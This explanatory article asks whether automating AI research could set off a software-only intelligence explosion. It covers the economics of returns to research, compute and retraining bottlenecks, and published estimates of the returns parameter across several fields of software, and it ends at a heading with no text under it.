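# Could AI software improvements alone cause an intelligence explosion? Returns to research, compute limits and retraining

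## What a software-only intelligence explosion would be

A software intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which progress in artificial intelligence (AI) keeps speeding up because AI systems produce better AI software, while the stock of computer hardware and the number of human researchers stay the same. The question is whether AI progress would speed up, hold steady or fade if AI systems became able to do all AI research on the same day that the supply of computing power ("compute") stopped growing.

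The underlying argument dates to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), in which the mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued, such a machine could design a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build the machine before the twentieth century ended.

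Good's argument doesn't separate better programs from better chips. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson separated them in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They start from AI systems that can replace any remote worker in research and development at a leading AI company, assume the hardware stays fixed from then on, and ask whether software gains alone can keep the loop going. "Software" here means nearly everything except the hardware: the design of the neural network, the training method, the ways of obtaining good data, the prompts, and the "scaffolding", the ordinary code around a model that lets it use tools or work with other models.

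A toy example from Eth and Davidson shows how software improvements alone might or might not cause an intelligence explosion. One AI researcher writes one paper a month. After two papers, AI software is twice as efficient to run, so the same hardware can run two AI researchers, who together write two papers a month. Ideas get harder to find, so the next doubling takes more papers than the last, and how many more determines whether progress speeds up or slows down.

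| Outcome | Papers needed for the first three doublings | Months each doubling takes |
|---|---|---|
| Progress fades | 2, 6, 18 | 2, 3, 4.5 |
| Progress holds steady | 2, 4, 8 | 2, 2, 2 |
| Progress speeds up | 2, 3, 4.5 | 2, 1.5, about 1.1 |

Research gets harder in every row. In the last row, the difficulty grows more slowly than the workforce, so each doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before. Mathematically, infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months, but physical limits would take effect before then.

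### Why hardware stays out of the question

The main reason is speed. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out that a company can use an improved AI system in its own research almost immediately, while better or more plentiful hardware has to wait for factories and buildings. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, new large data centres and new chip-making capacity take several years. Data centre construction has since sped up. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* database, which draws on satellite images and permits, shows the largest sites going from empty land to operation in under two years, but that is still much longer than a software change takes.

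The software-only case also matters for policy. Eth and Davidson observe that most proposals for governing AI rely on tracking hardware, and a loop that runs on software alone would quickly make hardware measurements a poor guide to what AI systems can do.

Holding hardware fixed is a simplification, since companies are expected to keep buying chips after they automate research. It also makes the test harder to pass. If progress would accelerate on a fixed stock of chips, it would accelerate more easily on a growing one.

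### Compute, efficiency and artificial researchers

AI companies use compute in three ways that matter here. Training compute is used to produce the model that the company will deploy or use itself. Experiment compute is used to test research ideas, often by training small trial models. Inference compute is used to run models after training, whether they are answering customers or doing research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that final training runs took about 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 and experiments took the other 90%. Companies can also move chips between uses. Eth and Davidson estimated in 2025 that the compute used to train a leading model could afterwards run probably hundreds of thousands of copies of it.

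Algorithmic efficiency measures how little compute a given level of performance requires. If a new method reaches the old result with half the compute, efficiency has doubled. Cunningham and colleagues report that the training compute needed to match GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or roughly 2.5 times a year.

Higher inference efficiency lets the same chips run more copies of an equally good model, while higher training efficiency lets them produce a better model. The effect of training efficiency is usually expressed as effective training compute, which is training compute multiplied by training efficiency. If a company makes its training methods four times as efficient and keeps the same number of chips, it has four times the effective training compute. Its next model should be about as good as one trained with the old methods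 on four times as many chips.

Automated research labour is the research that models do when they run, and economists measure it in equivalents of human researchers. Leading companies employ thousands of human researchers, and Chan and colleagues estimate how many equivalents one company could run. OpenAI has enough inference compute to generate around 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day. On a set of AI research tasks, models produced on average 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, about one working day. Dividing the daily capacity by the tokens per run gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, or 2 million to 200 million if the estimate is off by up to a factor of ten either way.

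That calculation assumes that an expert-level AI system would need about as much computing power to run as today's systems, but it might need more. Eth and Davidson consider a case where AI needs thousands of seconds of "thinking" to do what an expert does in one second. Ten million copies would then do the work of a few thousand experts, at least until efficiency improved.

Counting AI systems is also an odd way to measure intelligence. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, remark that infinitely many copies of GPT-2 would arguably make little difference to the world. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, similarly objects that much of the economic modelling lets AI researchers become more numerous but not more intelligent, and so describes an "efficiency explosion" or a "labour explosion". Ord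 regards such models as something like a lower bound, since the AI systems could also work on becoming more intelligent.

An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1% and the other inputs stay the same. If 1% more researchers produce 0.4% more improvement in a year, the elasticity of improvement with respect to researchers is 0.4.

### Four things that are easy to confuse

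Writers often call the whole subject "recursive self-improvement", but the phrase is too loose to help much. Ord uses it for everything from AI that gives human researchers a little assistance to AI that works alone, including loops that soon die out. Cunningham and colleagues found the usage so inconsistent that they based their analysis on narrower terms.

AI already helps with AI research. Chan and colleagues report that in March 2026, AI did 1% of Anthropic's research and development work on its own, with people supervising only in broad terms. By August it did 26%. This help creates a feedback loop, but so do better computer chips, which engineers use to design the next chips. Ho and Whitfill note that AI will continue to improve AI whether or not an explosion follows.

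Full automation means that AI does every research task. It would probably bring a large jump in speed, because the workforce would grow from thousands to the equivalent of millions. But the jump could be temporary. If each new improvement requires more work than the enlarged workforce can supply, progress slows again, though from a higher starting speed. Good did not account for this possibility when he wrote that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Cunningham and colleagues quote his sentence as an example of assuming that full automation is enough for an explosion. They respond that one may not follow if ideas become harder to find or if the feedback loop runs into a bottleneck.

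Full automation may not be necessary for an intelligence explosion. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) presents a model in which humans always keep some share of the research tasks. Progress can still accelerate without end if that share shrinks quickly enough and the amount of research AI does per unit of compute grows quickly enough. Both conditions are needed, because efficiency gains alone leave research held up by the tasks that only people can do, while automation alone spreads the same compute over more tasks.

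A software intelligence explosion is a self-sustaining acceleration in which the growth rate of AI software rises as the software gets better, while compute and human labour stay fixed. For this to happen, software that is 1% better has to raise the amount of improvement per month by more than 1%. Tadepalli's definition also requires the acceleration to last, which rules out the "growth spurts" that Cunningham and colleagues describe. For example, AI might become very good at optimising the low-level code that runs on chips, but if that code already reaches half of its possible efficiency, it can at most double in efficiency before the spurt ends. Chan and colleagues speak of an explosion only when the acceleration also compresses years of progress into months or less.

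Growth can also reach infinity on a definite date, as it did at eight months in the toy example. Cunningham and colleagues reserve "intelligence explosion" for this case, so the term's meaning varies between papers. In the most common models, any acceleration that lasts also reaches infinity on a definite date, but Ord shows that this comes from the particular equation those models use. If A is the level of AI software and it improves at a rate proportional to A times the logarithm of A, then A grows faster than any exponential but is finite at every date. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects a literal infinity. A model that predicts one can fit well over a large range of capabilities and still break down before the date when it reaches infinity.

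### The argument in six premises

The case for a software intelligence explosion needs all of the following to hold, at least for a while.

1. AI can supply the research labour. That includes deciding which experiments are worth running as well as writing the code for them. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) lists research taste and the choice of problems among the abilities that current systems lack. Chan and colleagues, on the other hand, cite work in which AI sometimes predicted better than human experts which research ideas would succeed.

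2. Returns to that labour exceed one. The returns to research, written r, are the number of times software doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. Above one, a growing AI workforce outpaces the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Estimates from past progress fall on both sides of the line.

3. Experiments do not need ever more compute. If a trustworthy test has to grow along with the largest training runs, a fixed stock of chips will leave millions of artificial researchers waiting for results. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes Epoch AI's version of the worry, which is that if labour and compute cannot easily replace each other, the acceleration lasts only until compute runs short.

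4. The gains do not depend on larger training runs or on scarce data. Some inventions pay off mainly at large scale, and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that these may make fast software progress difficult without more training compute. As for data, Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* concedes that shortages would slow an explosion and denies that they would stop it.

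5. Retraining and serial work do not halt the loop. Training a leading model can take three months or more, and an improvement that works only through a new model has to wait for it. Some discoveries also have to come one after another. Ho and Whitfill doubt that even infinitely many brilliant researchers could produce infinite progress in five minutes.

6. Much room for improvement remains. At the physical limit of what fixed hardware can do, r is zero. Eth and Davidson see no reason for that limit to lie just above human ability. They expect the first fully capable AI researchers to need far more computation in training than a human brain uses while growing up, which suggests that there is a good deal of waste to remove.

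These premises are not independent. Researchers estimate r from years when compute was growing quickly, so some of the apparent return to labour may be a return to chips. Eth and Davidson lowered their best guess for r from about 1–4 to about 0.5–2 for this reason, and the range now extends below the threshold of 1. If premise 3 or 4 is false, premise 2 may therefore be false too. If premise 6 is false, the theory could still be right but would matter less, because the loop could start and then stop before it had changed very much.

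Several researchers find the whole argument plausible. Chan and colleagues see "a coherent pathway" that fits the existing evidence, Eth and Davidson call an explosion "at least decently likely", and Tadepalli gets one in 49% of simulations. Nathan Lambert doubts it, arguing in Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* that each further task takes more resources to solve. He expects broad improvement across many tasks instead of runaway improvement in a few. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Those at leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics were more sceptical. Researchers raised technical doubts about explosive growth in sixteen of the interviews, but only two people clearly dismissed the idea that AI could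 recursively improve itself.

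## The condition for acceleration: returns to research above one

The toy example used invented figures for how many papers each doubling takes. Most models of a software intelligence explosion replace those figures with an equation from the economics of growth. Around 1990, growth theorists proposed that an economy's growth rate is proportional to its number of researchers, so that twice as many researchers would make it grow twice as fast for good. The economist Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of industrialised countries contradicts this. In his modified version, long-run growth depends on how fast the population grows. Applied to AI software, the equation is:

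dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

A is the software level, dA/dt is how much it improves per month, L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant for how productive each researcher is.

The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much research progress speeds up when more researchers work at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress per month. If λ is 0.75, they make only about 1.7 times as much, because some of them duplicate each other's work or spend their time coordinating, which economists call "stepping on toes".

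The exponent β (beta) describes how fast ideas get harder to find, or "fishing out". Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which turns the monthly improvement into a growth rate:

growth rate of A = δ × L^λ × A^(−β)

If β were 0, a fixed number of researchers could keep A growing at the same percentage rate forever. If β is 1, each doubling of A halves the growth rate that the same researchers can produce. AI research has already used up some easy gains that can be made only once. Tadepalli gives the examples of removing duplicated text from web training data and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training data.

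### Evidence that ideas get harder to find

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) checked whether β is 0 in several fields. They measured research effort as the number of skilled workers that research spending could hire, and research productivity as the growth rate of the technology divided by that effort. From 1971 to 2014 the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, but the research effort behind this growth rose 18-fold. In the US economy as a whole, research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41 since the 1930s, halving about every 13 years. It also fell for most crops and in more than 85% of the companies they studied. In some areas of cancer research, however, it rose for about a decade before it declined.

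An 18-fold fall in research productivity is weak evidence against an intelligence explosion, because it can result from a large amount of research rather than a high β. Bloom and colleagues calculated β by dividing the rate at which research productivity falls by the rate at which the technology improves. For chips, that is 7% a year divided by 35% a year, or 0.2. For the US economy, it is 3.4. Each doubling of chip density therefore raised the research effort needed to keep up the pace by only about 15%, while a doubling of economy-wide productivity would raise it more than tenfold. Ideas got harder to find in both cases, but a research workforce that doubled with every doubling of the technology would easily have kept up in chips and fallen far behind in the wider economy.

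With a fixed number of human researchers, growth slows whenever β is above 0. Each doubling takes 2^β times as long as the one before, so if β is 1 and the first doubling takes a year, the next two take two years and four years. Growth can stay steady only if the workforce keeps growing. A then grows λ/β times as fast as L, so long-run growth in Jones's version depends on population growth. The ratio λ/β is r, the returns to research.

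### When AI supplies the labour

In a later review of this family of models, Jones notes that growth could speed up if machines replace people in producing ideas. To see when it would, suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and that doubling the software level doubles the research labour those chips supply. Then L = kA, where k is a constant that depends on the amount of compute. The rest is substitution:

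1. Put kA in place of L: dA/dt = δ × (kA)^λ × A^(1−β).
2. Collect the powers of A: dA/dt = c × A^(1+λ−β), where c is the constant δ × k^λ.
3. Divide by A: growth rate of A = c × A^(λ−β).

Better software now has two effects on the growth rate. It enlarges the workforce, which multiplies the growth rate by A^λ, and it leaves harder problems, which divides the rate by A^β. As the software improves, growth therefore accelerates if λ > β, or equivalently if r > 1. The growth rate stays constant if λ = β and falls if λ < β.

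The ratio λ/β matches the earlier definition of r in terms of cumulative research. Tadepalli shows that, once A is well above its starting level, A^β grows in proportion to the running total of L^λ. If labour grows at a steady rate, each doubling of cumulative labour multiplies that total by 2^λ. A therefore grows by a factor of 2^(λ/β), which is r doublings.

Ord uses r for the whole exponent 1+λ−β instead of for λ/β. Both quantities pass 1 when λ equals β, so the condition for acceleration is the same, but they can otherwise differ widely. If λ is 1 and β is 0.2, as for chips, λ/β is 5 and Ord's exponent is 1.8.

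### Fading, steady and accelerating progress

The table shows how long successive doublings of software take for three values of r, when λ is 1 and the first doubling takes 100 days.

| r | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 10th | Total for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 100 days | 119 | 141 | 168 | 200 | 476 | 2,461 days |
| 1 | 100 days | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 1,000 days |
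| 1.2 | 100 days | 89 | 79 | 71 | 63 | 35 | 628 days |

The three cases look similar at first. The second doubling takes 119 days in one case and 89 in another, a difference an observer could easily miss because estimates of software progress are rough. By the tenth doubling, the first of these cases takes more than ten times as long as the second.

Progress with r below 1 can still be fast for a while. Eth and Davidson consider a case where r is 0.7 and the first doubling after full automation takes a month. Each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, yet software improves about 30-fold in a bit under a year. If r is 3 instead, each doubling takes 63% as long as the last, and the fifth takes less than five days.

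The value of r determines whether progress speeds up, and the difference λ−β determines how sharply. The growth rate varies as A^(λ−β), so the pace of progress doubles each time software has doubled 1/(λ−β) times. In the bottom row of the table, λ is 1 and β is 0.83, so the pace doubles after six doublings of software, and the seventh takes 50 days. If extra researchers mostly get in each other's way, λ is low, and a field can pass the threshold but accelerate very slowly. With λ at 0.3 and β at 0.25, r would still be 1.2, but the pace would double only after 20 doublings, by which point the software would be a million times better.

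### An example with estimated values

Chan and colleagues estimate the equation's parameters by averaging Ho and Whitfill's central values for three subfields of AI research, which gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. The difference is 0.39, so each doubling of software multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and the next doubling takes about 76% as long. They set the first doubling at 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software improvements take to double training efficiency.

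The pace of progress then doubles after about 2.6 doublings of software, which take nine or ten months. It reaches ten times today's pace after about 8.5 doublings. Chan and colleagues round this up to nine and add up the shrinking intervals between doublings, which start at 4.5, 3.4 and 2.6 months and total about 17 months. By then, a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

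The λ of 1.40 is unusually high. It means that twice as many researchers make 2.6 times as much progress, so they help each other more than they hinder each other. Bloom and colleagues mention earlier work that considered values above 1 because of network effects, but they found no consensus on the right value. Tadepalli and Ord both restrict λ to 1 or less. If λ is 1 and r stays the same, β is 0.72, and reaching the tenfold pace takes about 23 months instead of 17. Progress would still accelerate, because acceleration depends only on r.

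The result also depends on the length of the first doubling, because every later interval scales with it. The example uses 4.5 months, which is today's pace with human researchers in charge, so it leaves out any jump in speed when millions of artificial researchers start work. If that jump cut the first doubling to one month, the pace would increase another tenfold in under four months.

### Does research labour grow in proportion to software?

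The derivation depends on L = kA. This is easy to justify when A measures inference efficiency, which determines how many copies the chips can run. It is harder to justify when A measures training efficiency, which makes the model better. Chan and colleagues assume that the effective number of researchers still rises in proportion to A, but call this assumption "potentially questionable". Existing estimates of r nevertheless use training efficiency.

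The condition is quite sensitive to how much research labour each doubling of A adds. Suppose that doubling A multiplies research labour by 2^η (eta) instead of by 2. The condition for acceleration then becomes λη > β, one of the two conditions in Tadepalli's model. With a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, η must exceed 0.72, so each doubling of software must enlarge the effective workforce by at least 65%. If it adds only 60%, progress slows down.

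Labour could also grow faster than A if greater numbers can't make up for lower ability, as with the endless copies of GPT-2. Making a model smarter would then add more research labour than the equation allows for. The equation implies, implausibly in Tadepalli's view, that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

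The value of λ/β also depends on how software level is measured. Software level has no natural scale, so someone could measure it by the square of the compute it saves instead of by the compute itself. That would halve β and double λ/β without changing anything in the world. Eth and Davidson fix the scale by counting a capability improvement as a doubling if it raises AI's output of useful thinking as much as a doubling of efficiency would. This makes L proportional to A, but researchers then need to know how much useful thinking each improvement adds, and nobody has measured that well.

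### Do the exponents stay constant?

Eth and Davidson give two reasons to expect a roughly constant r. First, a typical discovery improves software by some percentage, and if research problems vary enormously in difficulty, each doubling of total effort should solve about the same number of new problems. Second, the costs of transistors and solar panels fell by a regular percentage with every doubling of cumulative production, for decades and over several orders of magnitude. Those trends are measured against production rather than research, although research spending on both technologies was also growing. Eth and Davidson concede that a mistake about the form of the relationship between research effort and software progress could overturn their analysis.

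Chan and colleagues add that economists have tested such models on technologies growing by a few percent a year, while an intelligence explosion would involve far higher rates. Cunningham and colleagues don't assume constant exponents, so in their framework the condition for acceleration can hold at one level of software and fail at a higher one. It has to fail eventually, as software nears the limits of the hardware. We can therefore use an estimate of r from past data to judge whether progress would begin to accelerate if AI took over research at about today's level of software, but not how long the acceleration would last.

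### What if research needs more than labour?

The equation's only inputs are labour and the software itself. Real AI research also uses data and experiment compute, which Chan and colleagues leave out for simplicity. Past estimates of r come from periods when compute was growing, and the equation shows how much that growth could matter. Suppose that, of the 1.40 in their example, 0.9 came from researchers and 0.5 from experiment compute growing at the same rate. With compute fixed, only the 0.9 would count, and progress would fade because 0.9 is less than the β of 1.01.

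The same caution applies to chips. A β of 0.2 implies an r of 5 if λ is 1, but Bloom and colleagues counted research spending, which pays for equipment as well as people. Chan and colleagues note that r would be lower if only the labour increased. If extra labour can't make up for missing compute, λ also shrinks as the artificial workforce grows, so an r that starts above 1 could fall below 1 long before software reaches any physical limit.

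### Why the equation reaches infinity

As in the toy example, infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period whenever λ is larger than β. In Chan and colleagues' example, that period is about 19 months. Progress reaches the tenfold pace in month 17, so all later doublings fit into the last two months. The twentieth doubling takes less than a day, and later ones take hours and eventually minutes.

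Chan and colleagues expect the equation to break down before then, because chip speed is limited and some research steps can't start until others finish. Ord compares this to population growth. An exponential curve fits well at first because crowding hardly matters, but crowding matters more as the population grows and eventually stops the growth. Similarly, a limit whose effect is too small to notice in today's data could end an acceleration in software well before month 19.

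## What past software progress says about the returns

Researchers estimate r from past research by people, because nobody has yet observed AI doing all AI research on a fixed stock of chips. They compare how fast a type of software improved with how fast the research effort behind it grew.

### Estimating r from two growth rates

When software and research labour both grow steadily, software grows λ/β times as fast as labour. The simplest method therefore divides one growth rate by the other:

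r = λ/β = (growth rate of A) / (growth rate of L)

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) call this the naive method in *Estimating Idea Production* and use it to check more careful ones. In computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images, the compute needed to train a model to a given level of performance halved about every 9 months between 2012 and 2022. Their naive estimate of 1.45 implies that the number of people publishing on the subject doubled about every 13 months. In those 13 months, efficiency doubled about 1.45 times, reaching 2.7 times its starting level. If AI did the research, its labour would also grow 2.7-fold, more than the doubling of research input that produced the improvement, so progress would accelerate.

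Data from steady growth can be used to estimate the ratio r = λ/β but not λ and β separately, because any pair with the right ratio fits equally well. For computer vision, Erdil and colleagues' 90% interval runs from 0.29 to 6.02 for λ and from 0.22 to 4.05 for β. The pace of an explosion depends on λ−β, so it would remain almost unknown even with a good estimate of r.

### Chess and four other kinds of software

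The best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers regularly measure its playing strength. Erdil and colleagues converted gains in strength into equivalent savings in computing time, which gave 255 measurements of software efficiency between 2013 and 2024. They measured research input by the number of tests completed each day on Fishtest, where developers try out proposed changes. Efficiency grew 55% a year and testing grew 23% a year, so the naive method gives an r of 2.4.

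They then fitted the whole equation to the data, allowing for random fluctuations and sudden jumps such as the one in 2020, when Stockfish began using a small neural network to evaluate positions. The observed history was most probable with a λ of 0.39 and a β of 0.48, for an r of 0.83. The naive method was wrong by a factor of almost three because Stockfish wasn't improving at its steady rate. With an r of 0.83 and testing up 23% a year, steady growth would be only about 19% a year. Software can improve faster than that for a while if the effort is already large compared with the difficulty of the remaining problems.

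An r of 0.83 is below the threshold, but its standard error is 0.15, so the data don't rule out a value of 1. Because the tests are runs on computers, Erdil and colleagues' chess estimate is also closer to the return to more experiments than to more researchers.

They had only an average rate of progress for four other fields. They began with a deliberately vague assumption about r, centred on 1 with a 90% range from 0.03 to 37, and updated it using that rate and the number of authors in OpenAlex, a database of academic papers. The updated central value of r was 1.44 for computer vision and 1.58 for reinforcement learning, in which an AI system learns by trial and error. It was 1.08 for linear programming, a standard method for problems such as scheduling, and 3.54 for SAT solvers, programs that work out whether a logical formula can be true.

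The figure for SAT solvers is the highest and has the weakest basis. Erdil and colleagues based it on a remark in an earlier paper that better algorithms had mattered at least as much as better hardware, and on the usual two-year doubling time for hardware.

With one observation per field, nobody can test whether the equation fits or whether research effort caused the progress. Erdil and colleagues ran that test on Bloom and colleagues' data for the US economy, which cover 66 years. Productivity and the number of researchers had risen so closely together that the 66 observations gave only about as much information for separating λ from β as three would. Erdil and colleagues couldn't reject the hypothesis that the number of researchers had no effect. They could reject it in chess, although they warn that developers may also test more when progress looks promising. For the AI fields, the causal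 link is a reasonable assumption, but the intervals don't include the chance that it is wrong.

### Language models

Ho and Whitfill applied the same Bayesian method to language models, computer vision and reinforcement learning. They took rates of software progress from earlier studies and counted papers instead of authors, since more productive researchers publish more. Their central estimate of r for language models was 1.89, with a 90% interval from 1.07 to 3.21, the only published interval for a field of AI that lies entirely above 1. For computer vision they estimated 1.26, compared with Erdil and colleagues' 1.44, which gives some idea of how much the choice between two sensible counting methods can matter.

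In their second approach, they count both people and compute at OpenAI from 2022 to 2025. Each year, the training efficiency of language models tripled, while OpenAI's staff grew 2.3-fold and its spending on compute grew 3.7-fold. As continuous growth rates, these are 1.1, 0.85 and 1.3.

To combine staff and compute into one research input, Ho and Whitfill needed a weight for each. In a competitive market, the elasticity of output with respect to an input should equal that input's share of spending. They put compute's share of OpenAI's research spending at 59% to 75% and used the midpoint of 67%. The lower figure comes from OpenAI's 2024 budget of about $1 billion for research compute and $700 million for salaries. The calculation is then:

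1. Growth of the combined input: 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 ≈ 1.15 a year.
2. Returns: r = 1.1 / 1.15 ≈ 0.96.

Across the range of compute shares, r is between 0.93 and 0.99, just below the threshold. This approach doesn't depend on publications, but it assumes that software progressed at a constant rate. Ho and Whitfill consider the evidence for that weak, and suspect that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, sped up progress.

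### From measured values to a judgement

Eth and Davidson used their judgement to set the range for Forethought, building on Erdil and colleagues' results. They gave most weight to the estimate for computer vision, which they considered closer to leading AI systems than chess or logic programs are. As an outside check, they looked at algorithms in general and found that the median class became 28% more efficient each year on very large problems, while US programming jobs and computer science degrees grew by about 7% a year. Dividing 28% by 7% gives an r of 4, which they advise readers to treat with particular caution.

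Eth and Davidson then adjusted their estimates upward for two reasons. The measurements cover training methods, but better training combines with other gains, such as better scaffolding or techniques that let a model produce text faster. They thought this could raise r by up to a factor of two. New capabilities, which efficiency measures only partly capture, could plausibly double r again. Applying both adjustments in full to the computer vision estimate would give 5.6, but they settled on a range of about 1 to 4.

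They then lowered this range to about 0.5–2 to allow for fixed compute. The lower end applies if progress needs large experiments, and the upper end if improvements that need little compute, such as prompting and scaffolding, can yield large gains. Davidson had made similar reductions in an earlier online comment, lowering the median estimate to about 3 to allow for growth in the number of experiments, then lowering it further to allow for the fixed scale of the hardware.

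Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) describes a simulation by Davidson and Houlden that holds compute constant and lets research labour rise in proportion to software. They assumed an r of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. According to Tadepalli, this value is again based on computer vision.

The table lists the published values. Its intervals are 90% for Erdil and colleagues' four smaller datasets and for Ho and Whitfill's estimates, and 95% for chess and for Tadepalli.

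| Study | Field | Measure of software | Research input | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess, 2013–2024 | Computing time for equal play | Tests per day | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer vision, 2012–2022 | Training efficiency | Authors | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Reinforcement learning, 2015–2019 | Training data needed | Authors | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
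| Erdil and colleagues | SAT solvers, 1997–2018 | Solving efficiency | Authors | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Linear programming, 1998–2018 | Solving efficiency | Authors | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | Training efficiency | Papers | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | Training efficiency | Papers | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Reinforcement learning | Rate from earlier studies | Papers | Between 1 and 1.89 | Overlaps the two above |
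| Ho and Whitfill | Language models, OpenAI, 2022–2025 | Training efficiency | Staff and compute | About 0.96 | 0.93–0.99 from compute share alone |
| Eth and Davidson | Several, compute growing | Mixed | Mixed | None | 1–4 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several, compute fixed | Mixed | Mixed | None | 0.5–2 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | Assumed value | Assumed value | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Tadepalli | Language models | Mainly inference efficiency | Staff | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

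Most of the central values are above 1, but the rows share much of their evidence. Three of the other studies rely at least partly on computer vision or on Erdil and colleagues' results, and both sets of Bayesian estimates take their research input from OpenAlex. A mistake in the vision trend or in OpenAlex would therefore affect many rows.

### Counting research effort

Measuring research effort by counting authors assumes that everyone is equally productive. If a growing field attracts researchers who contribute less than those already in it, effective research effort grows more slowly than the number of authors, and the estimated r is too low. For example, if effective effort in computer vision had doubled every 18 months instead of every 13, the naive estimate of r would be 2 instead of 1.45.

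It is also hard to decide whose work to count. The transformer, the network design behind most language models, uses "residual connections", which owe much to computer vision research. A count of language researchers alone leaves out that work, but including all vision researchers adds a lot of work that never helped language models. Erdil and colleagues note that narrow counts often grow faster than broad ones when a field is new, because they start from a smaller base.

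The OpenAI estimate has the same problem, because it leaves out academic research. Ho and Whitfill think academic staff and compute have probably grown more slowly than those of AI companies, so including them would show slower growth in research input and a higher r. But they add that the correction might be small, because inventions from outside the leading companies may be much less useful. It isn't clear that those inventions work at the scale of the largest models.

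The counts could soon err in the other direction. Counting only human staff would leave out the growing share of research that AI does on its own and attribute the resulting progress to people, making r look too high. The estimates in the table mostly predate this change, but anyone repeating them with 2026 data would have to correct for it.

### Progress that came from compute

Growth in compute is the most serious source of upward bias in estimates of r. In Ho and Whitfill's figures for OpenAI, dividing software growth by staff growth alone gives an r of 1.29 (1.1 / 0.85), and including compute lowers it to 0.96. But 0.96 is the return when staff and compute grow together, and in a software intelligence explosion only labour grows.

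Ho and Whitfill make a simple correction for this by assuming a "Cobb-Douglas" relationship, in which 1% more labour always raises research output by the same percentage, however scarce compute becomes. Labour's share of the research input is about a third, so r falls to about a third of its measured value. The OpenAI estimate drops to 0.32, the paper-based estimate for language models from 1.89 to 0.63, and the computer vision estimate from 1.26 to 0.42, all well below the threshold.

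The size of this correction depends on the weight given to compute. For language models, where r is 1.89 before the correction, it stays above 1 as long as compute's weight is below 47%. For computer vision, the limit is 21%. Ho and Whitfill infer their weight of 67% from OpenAI's spending, which is indirect evidence. Nobody has measured the weight by giving similar research teams different amounts of compute.

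Davidson gives a reason to think the correction is too large. The most important experiments may be those that use about as much compute as training a leading model. Since those training runs have grown along with the supply of compute, researchers can't run more of these experiments than before. Growing compute would then explain less of past progress than it seems to. Davidson also gives a reason to think the correction is too small. Each increase in scale may have opened up easy discoveries that nobody could have made before, and on fixed hardware those discoveries would run out.

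### Training, inference and later improvements

Most estimates use training efficiency, but the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on inference efficiency, which can improve at a different rate. For example, if a new method matches an old model with one half the size, running it takes half as much compute, and training it takes a quarter as much because the smaller model also needs about half as much data. If all progress were of this kind, inference efficiency would grow half as fast as training efficiency, and the estimate for language models would fall from 1.89 to about 0.95.

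Other techniques, such as training a small model to imitate a large one or storing a model's numbers with less precision, improve only inference. The limited evidence suggests that the two kinds of efficiency have improved at roughly the same rate. Eth and Davidson cite OpenAI's finding for image recognition that training efficiency doubled every 16 months and inference efficiency every 15. For language models, training efficiency doubled about every 8 months, while the amount of text a dollar buys at constant quality doubled about every 3.6 months. The 3.6-month figure also reflects cheaper hardware and lower profit margins, so it overstates the gains from software. Tadepalli's estimate, the only one in the table that relies mainly on inference efficiency, is close to 1.

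It is therefore unclear whether using training efficiency makes estimates of r too high or too low. Even if inference efficiency has improved more slowly than training efficiency, these estimates could still be too low if smarter researchers are worth more than extra ones.

Leaving out improvements made after training has a clearer effect, which is to make r too low. These improvements include fine-tuning (further training on selected examples), prompting and scaffolding. Eth and Davidson cite an analysis which found that a single such improvement often helped a model as much as a fivefold increase in training compute, at least in particular areas, and occasionally as much as a hundredfold increase.

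How much post-training gains raise r depends on how often they arrive, because r depends on growth and a one-time gain soon stops contributing to it. A fivefold gain spread over five years would raise the yearly improvement in language models from 3-fold to about 4.1-fold, and r by about 29%. To double r, post-training gains would have to match all the measured progress in training efficiency every year.

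### Which models researchers observe

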